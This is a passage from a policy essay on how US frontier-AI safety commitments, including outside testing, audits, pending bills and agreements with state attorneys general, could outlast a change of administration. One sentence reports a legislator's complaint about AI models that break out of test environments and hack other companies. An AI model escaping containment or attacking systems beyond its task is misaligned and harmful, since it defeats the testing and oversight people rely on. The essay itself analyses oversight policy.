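The administration has also tried to stop a private lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights group, has sued over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce it. Bot Mutiny reports that the Justice Department, citing national security and the military's use of xAI's model, has asked a federal judge in Mississippi to declare that the case cannot proceed over the government's objection. If the department wins, a private right to enforce a public duty may offer less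 protection than Congress intended when an administration is unwilling to enforce that duty itself. Mobley's position is stronger because he wants a remedy for his own rejections.

### Should the states lead?

The best argument for state leadership is that no single election can replace every enforcer. Massachusetts acted on inaccurate refusal letters after the CFPB withdrew its guidance, and Texas, whose attorney general belonged to a different party from Massachusetts's, acted against misleading AI claims. States can also test an approach and drop it without committing the whole country. Colorado abandoned its broad duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, while California adopted regulations in 2025 that treat some providers of automated hiring tools as employers' agents.

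Companies answer that 50 sets of duties are expensive even when they do not contradict one another. For example, a developer can meet both California's and New York's incident deadlines by reporting within the shorter applicable deadline, but it still has to keep track of two definitions and deal with two offices. A large developer can afford that more easily than a small one. Conflicts where obeying one state's law means breaking another's are harder to find.

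Lin's ruling on California law points to a partial answer. Workday had objected to California's reach, but Lin warned that its argument would perversely expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world," according to Law360. Applying the law of a company's home state is simpler, but Californians would effectively set rules for people who cannot vote there.

States also differ greatly in their ability to enforce the laws they pass. An attorney general can compare a company's advertising with its records, as Texas did. Testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists and sometimes classified information, which the federal testing office has and most states do not. SB 53 partly avoids this difficulty by requiring developers to publish safety plans, but the state still needs people who can judge whether the plans are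 adequate.

Elections change state enforcement too. Voters choose the attorney general in 43 states, and a new one can neglect a settlement or drop a lawsuit just as a federal agency can. Paxton ran for the US Senate in 2026 instead of seeking another term, so his successor will inherit the Pieces agreement in January 2027 with more than two years left. OpenAI has also made safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose successors will have to decide whether to enforce them.

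## How can a safety commitment be written to outlast an administration?

A safety commitment is most likely to outlast an administration if it is in a statute, binds companies from a fixed date without waiting for an agency to act, and lets someone outside the federal government enforce it. Few commitments on frontier AI have all three features. To see what each one adds, we can compare how the same commitment would fare in several legal forms if a president who opposes it took office in January 2029.

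### One commitment in five forms

Suppose a developer must let an outside evaluator test each frontier model for dangerous abilities before release, and must publish the result. The table gives possible wording for each form of this commitment. The consent order and the decree both settle an FTC deception case over tests that the developer advertised but never ran.

| Form | Possible wording | Who could end it | How soon | Who could object |
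|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department guidance | "Developers should arrange an outside test before release and publish the result." | The department | The first day | Almost nobody, because guidance gives nobody a right |
| FTC consent order | "For 20 years, the company shall not release a covered model until an outside evaluator has tested it and the company has published the result." | The FTC, by a vote | Weeks, if the company agrees | Outsiders could complain but would probably lack standing to sue |
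| Consent decree | The same terms, entered as a court's judgment | The court | Months or longer | Outside groups, if the judge lets them; any state that joined the case |
| Company promise | "We will not release a frontier model until an outside evaluator has tested it, and we will publish the result." | The company | At once | Customers and investors; state attorneys general, if the company misleads people |
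| Statute | "A developer shall not release a covered model until an outside evaluator has tested it and the developer has published the result." | Congress | A year or more, if ever | Legislators, and anyone the statute allows to sue |

A settlement binds only one developer, while a statute applies the same requirements to all its competitors. Under a settlement, rivals could release untested models while the developer waited for an evaluator, so it would have good reason to accept, as Rytr did, if the FTC offered to cancel the order. Since *Slaughter*, the president could also dismiss a commissioner who objected.

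The decree would be harder to end. A judge would ask what had changed since the settlement, and in *Townstone* a change of leadership was not enough. Some of the banks whose decrees ended early also had a limited task that they could promise to finish, such as spending a loan fund. A developer that keeps releasing models would always have more testing to do. But under a new administration, the FTC could stop checking compliance on the first day. The original negotiators could guard against this by having the court appoint a monitor, paid by the developer, who reports to the judge.

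An election does not cancel a company's promise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have recently agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadlines are for an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of that accord as nonbinding. A company that dropped its auditor next year would not break the law merely by doing so, but it would risk a deception case if it kept telling customers that the audits continued.

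The statute is the only version that a hostile president could not end alone or with the company's help. Officials could still decline to enforce it, and courts seldom intervene when they do.

### What should the statute contain?

A statute's wording determines how much officials can undo by neglect. A weak version might read, "The Secretary of Commerce may require outside testing of frontier models." A hostile secretary could leave that statute in force and never require a test. Changing "may" to "shall" would give the secretary a duty to require testing, but somebody would have to sue to enforce it. The wording in the table is stronger because it applies directly to the developer.

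Even then, the secretary could keep the duty from taking effect by never defining "covered model" or never licensing an evaluator. The statute therefore needs its own definition, which applies until a rule changes it, and a fallback for choosing evaluators. For example, if the department has licensed nobody by a certain date, the statute could require a developer to hire a qualified firm of its choice that has no financial interest in the developer.

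Congress used a strict default in 1984, when many members distrusted the Reagan administration's Environmental Protection Agency. The law banned the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on land, in stages, unless the agency set treatment standards by dates fixed in the statute. Companies would face a ban if the agency did nothing, so they needed it to act. The agency completed its last main group of standards in May 1990, as the final deadline arrived. This is one program in a different industry, but it is good evidence that a strict default can make businesses want the regulator to act.

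The table matches each drafting choice to the failure it answers and separates evidence from inference.

| Choice | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Specific statutory text | Officials reinterpret the duty until little remains | Evidence: courts have rejected new agency readings since *Loper Bright* |
| Deadlines for the agency | Officials delay | Mixed evidence: courts can order late action, but only if someone sues |
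| Defaults that apply if the agency does nothing | Officials never start | Evidence from hazardous waste law; inference for AI |
| More than one enforcer | The federal enforcer loses interest | Evidence from hiring and lending, including *Mobley*; inference for frontier models |
| Court approval before an agency releases a company | Officials cancel an obligation without opposition | Evidence from a handful of settlements with lenders |
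| Public reporting | Testing becomes weaker and nobody notices | Mostly inference |
| Protected funding | Congress or the White House starves the agency | Evidence that it is not enough alone |

A public reporting requirement may be useful because a missing report could give people the concrete injury they need to sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters challenge the Federal Election Commission's refusal to treat a lobbying group as a political committee, a status that would have required the group to disclose its donors. The voters were injured because they could not obtain information that, on their reading, the law required the group to publish. The election statute also gave people an express right to sue when the commission dismissed their complaints.

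A statute on frontier models could copy both features by requiring developers to publish test reports and letting people sue if the department ignored a complaint about a missing report. The Supreme Court has since become stricter about who may sue, notably in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), so plaintiffs would probably have to explain why they needed the report. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would have a stronger reason than someone who was only curious.

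Developers would want to redact some of what they publish. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the audits in a June 2026 draft bill because they could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern is fair, especially for a report that describes how someone got around a model's safeguards. But a developer that chooses its own redactions can hide a bad result. A sensible compromise would let the developer withhold technical details but require it to publish the evaluator's conclusion.

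Protected funding did not shield the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from its own director or from Congress. Congress had let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on annual spending bills. In February 2025, acting director Russell Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress amended the law to cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

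Funding matters most if the government does the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement run through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would bind developers only as far as the center's capacity allows. The institute also points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

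Government testing would be more independent of developers than private evaluation, but less independent of the president. A hostile administration could reassign government testers in a week, but it would have no direct control over a private firm that developers had to hire. That firm, however, may go easy on the developers that pay it. For durability alone, private evaluators are the safer choice, provided the law stops developers from tying payment to a favorable result.

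### The three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

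All three bills will probably have to start again, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. The next Congress, with Democrats in control of both houses, begins on January 3, 2027. Its new leaders can bring bills to a vote that their predecessors would not. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. But the sponsors still need either President Trump's support or enough Republicans to override his veto, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Maloy.

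In the table, the descriptions of the bills come from Hashim and colleagues, and the last column is inference.

| Bill | Who tests | Limit on release | Easiest way for hostile officials to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | License no evaluators, if the revised bill keeps the July wording |
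| MONITOR | Independent organizations | A model needs government approval | Approve everything |
| SAFE | Government evaluators working inside the companies | A model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Withdraw the evaluators or lower the standards |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Some duties in the July version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would take effect without any action by the Commerce Department. One year after enactment, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They would also have to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

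That audit would mainly check whether a developer had followed its own framework. Only the very largest developers would face a second check, in which evaluators licensed by the department would assess whether the framework was good enough. This second check would begin a year after the department licensed the first evaluator with capacity to take a client. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, but the licensing provisions set no date for granting a license. A hostile secretary could keep the second check from ever starting by licensing no one. The firm best placed to sue would be one whose application the department had ignored.

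A developer would have to publish its risk assessments when it released a model and disclose to what extent it had used a third party. Neither check is the same as the outside test in the worked example, because the reporting section does not make an outside test a condition of release.

Under the July text, the department could also raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies are covered, after notice and comment, but it could not lower them. This is odd because the bill requires officials to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which generally let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power. If dangerous models began to appear below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the department would have to ask Congress to lower it.

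State attorneys general could sue to enforce the reporting and audit duties, which ought to keep those duties enforceable if the Justice Department doesn't act. But a state would first have to opt in under regulations that the Commerce Department "may" write. If Commerce never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. The Justice Department could also pause a state's case by suing over the same violations. The state could resume its case if the federal one ended without a binding resolution, but probably not if the Justice Department had agreed to a token penalty in a court judgment.

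The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Combined with those limits on lawsuits, this could have left states with few alternatives. Trahan's November revision leaves stronger state laws in place, which makes the bill considerably more durable. If the revised bill keeps the other clauses, two small amendments would fix the worst of them. Congress could let states opt in by letter, and it could require developers to choose their own evaluator if the department has licensed none by a set date.

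#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

The MONITOR Act has a much stricter default. Developers could not release an advanced model without approval, so officials who ignored the law would halt new releases, and companies would protest long before safety groups did. An administration that opposed oversight would have to grant approvals, most easily by granting them automatically. Requiring it to publish the test results and its reasons would make automatic approval harder to hide.

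Under a licensing law, officials could also delay approval for a company they disliked and speed it up for one they favored, so the law would need deadlines and a right to appeal. Hashim and colleagues say the bill in effect formalizes the administration's current approach, but a statute could at least replace secret terms with published ones.

On testing, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the worked example and goes further, because evaluators would examine models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Jacobs said the aim was that safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would depend instead on government evaluators, and a hostile administration could stop sending them. The testing duty would then disappear in practice if the final text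 let developers go ahead without an evaluator, whereas if they had to wait for one, companies would demand that the government provide it.

The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final text lets injured people sue, this liability may prove the draft's most durable part, because a president cannot withdraw a private lawsuit. The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about a different proposal, called liability the backstop that gives other duties consequences. It also warned that legislators still have to turn the general principle into a workable standard.

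Timing is the draft's main weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law after July 20, 2027, those measures would begin under the next president. Opponents could spend those 18 months seeking a delay, as they did in Colorado and Europe, and few companies would yet have built anything they wanted to protect. Congress could reduce the risk by starting the simplest duties, such as publishing existing test results, within a few months.

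### Commitments that no federal agency controls

OpenAI made some of its most detailed safety commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025 it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. It needed both attorneys general not to block the change. OpenAI agreed that the foundation would keep control and that the company's directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also promised advance notice of major changes in its governance.

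The two attorneys general can enforce these undertakings, which have a firmer basis than a bare promise because state law already gives both offices power to supervise charities. Members of the public cannot sue for a breach. Either attorney general could presumably agree with OpenAI to amend the terms that office negotiated, without asking a judge, but no president can amend them. The commitments therefore depend on state elections and on whether the two offices can tell from outside if a safety committee is doing its job. They also leave the decision to people within OpenAI's own structure and do not guarantee an outside test.

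Outside evaluators gained better access late in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

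A hostile administration could not cancel any of these arrangements. The companies and evaluators can enforce them against each other as far as their contracts allow, and can agree to change them. An evaluator that lost access would be unlikely to win much in court. Its main leverage is to leave and explain why, which would embarrass a company that had advertised its openness. That threat works only while customers, investors or staff care, and an evaluator that publicly leaves one developer may worry that others will refuse it access.

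A company that wants people to believe such a promise could use California's SB 53 to make it firmer now, without waiting for Congress. The law requires Anthropic to publish and follow a safety framework. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into that framework, the state's attorney general could enforce the commitment. Anthropic could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

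### What if the lasting rule is wrong?

The main objection to durable AI rules is that any wording that protects good rules from a hostile administration also makes bad rules harder for a sensible one to change. Even people who want more oversight share this concern. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, supported the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases but warned that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work."

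The requirement to test a model before release shows how easily this could happen. It is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when outsiders can use it. But Jacobs has complained of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. A developer could obey the rule and still cause that kind of harm with an unreleased model. The July FRONTIER text and the SAFE draft both cover internal use, but a law written in 2023 might well have left it out, and its supporters would now have to amend a statute they had worked to make permanent.

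A weak statute could also take the place of a better one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that passing a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could forestall stronger regulation, and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws.

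Legislators often have to accept a weaker rule to pass one at all. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the most powerful models, and a year later he signed SB 53, which left that requirement out. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a requirement is useful but weaker than a duty to let outsiders test models. Guidance can be more ambitious because it does not need a majority in two chambers.

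Congress could correct a mistake by amending the law, but a rule that depends on Congress noticing each change in AI will often be late. Congress does sometimes draft quickly. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject, but it has not become law. Drafters can build change into a law in three main ways, each of which makes it somewhat less durable.

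#### Fixed duties with adjustable standards

Congress can put the parts it expects to last in the statute and leave the rest to agency rules. The duty to give an evaluator access and publish the result should last, as should a list of serious harms to test for, such as help with biological weapons. The tests, passing scores and computing thresholds will need to change, partly because developers may train models on old tests.

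Officials hostile to a safety commitment would control whatever parts of it their agency can adjust. They could choose an easy test, and developers would then publish excellent results that meant very little. Congress can set a minimum that no rule may go below, but the minimum may itself become outdated. That risk is lower if the minimum is based on harm rather than technology. For example, the July FRONTIER text defines catastrophic risk partly by whether an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. That threshold will mean the same thing in ten years, while a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may not.

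#### Scheduled review

The July FRONTIER text would require officials to review the framework rules every year and the thresholds every two years, and to publish their decision on the thresholds. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would start with a testing program and give officials 360 days to recommend permanent oversight based on what they learn.

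Drug regulation offers some evidence that regular review can work. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years. It has done so six times, under presidents of both parties, and has used the renewals to update drug law. The fees help explain this record, because companies want their products reviewed on time. But each renewal also gives the industry a chance to bargain for easier terms, and regular reviews of AI testing would give developers the same chance. A hostile agency could also hold every review on schedule and find each time that nothing needed strengthening.

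#### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. This is the strongest protection against a rule that has become useless, but it gives up the main advantage of a statute. Opponents normally have to win a vote to remove a law, but with a sunset clause they can end it by preventing a renewal vote.

The authority for a federal program to protect chemical plants from terrorist attacks expired on July 28, 2023, and government inspections under it stopped. The House had voted 409-1 that month to extend the program, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. A testing requirement for frontier models could lapse the same way if it needed renewal, and it would have much richer opponents.

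A sunset clause does less damage when the provision that expires is one that limits oversight. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The states would then have regained their powers unless Congress acted. Drafters could treat exemptions the same way. If officials excused a type of model from outside testing, the exemption could expire after three years unless they justified it again. Developers would have less certainty, but also a reason to produce evidence that the exempt models were safe.
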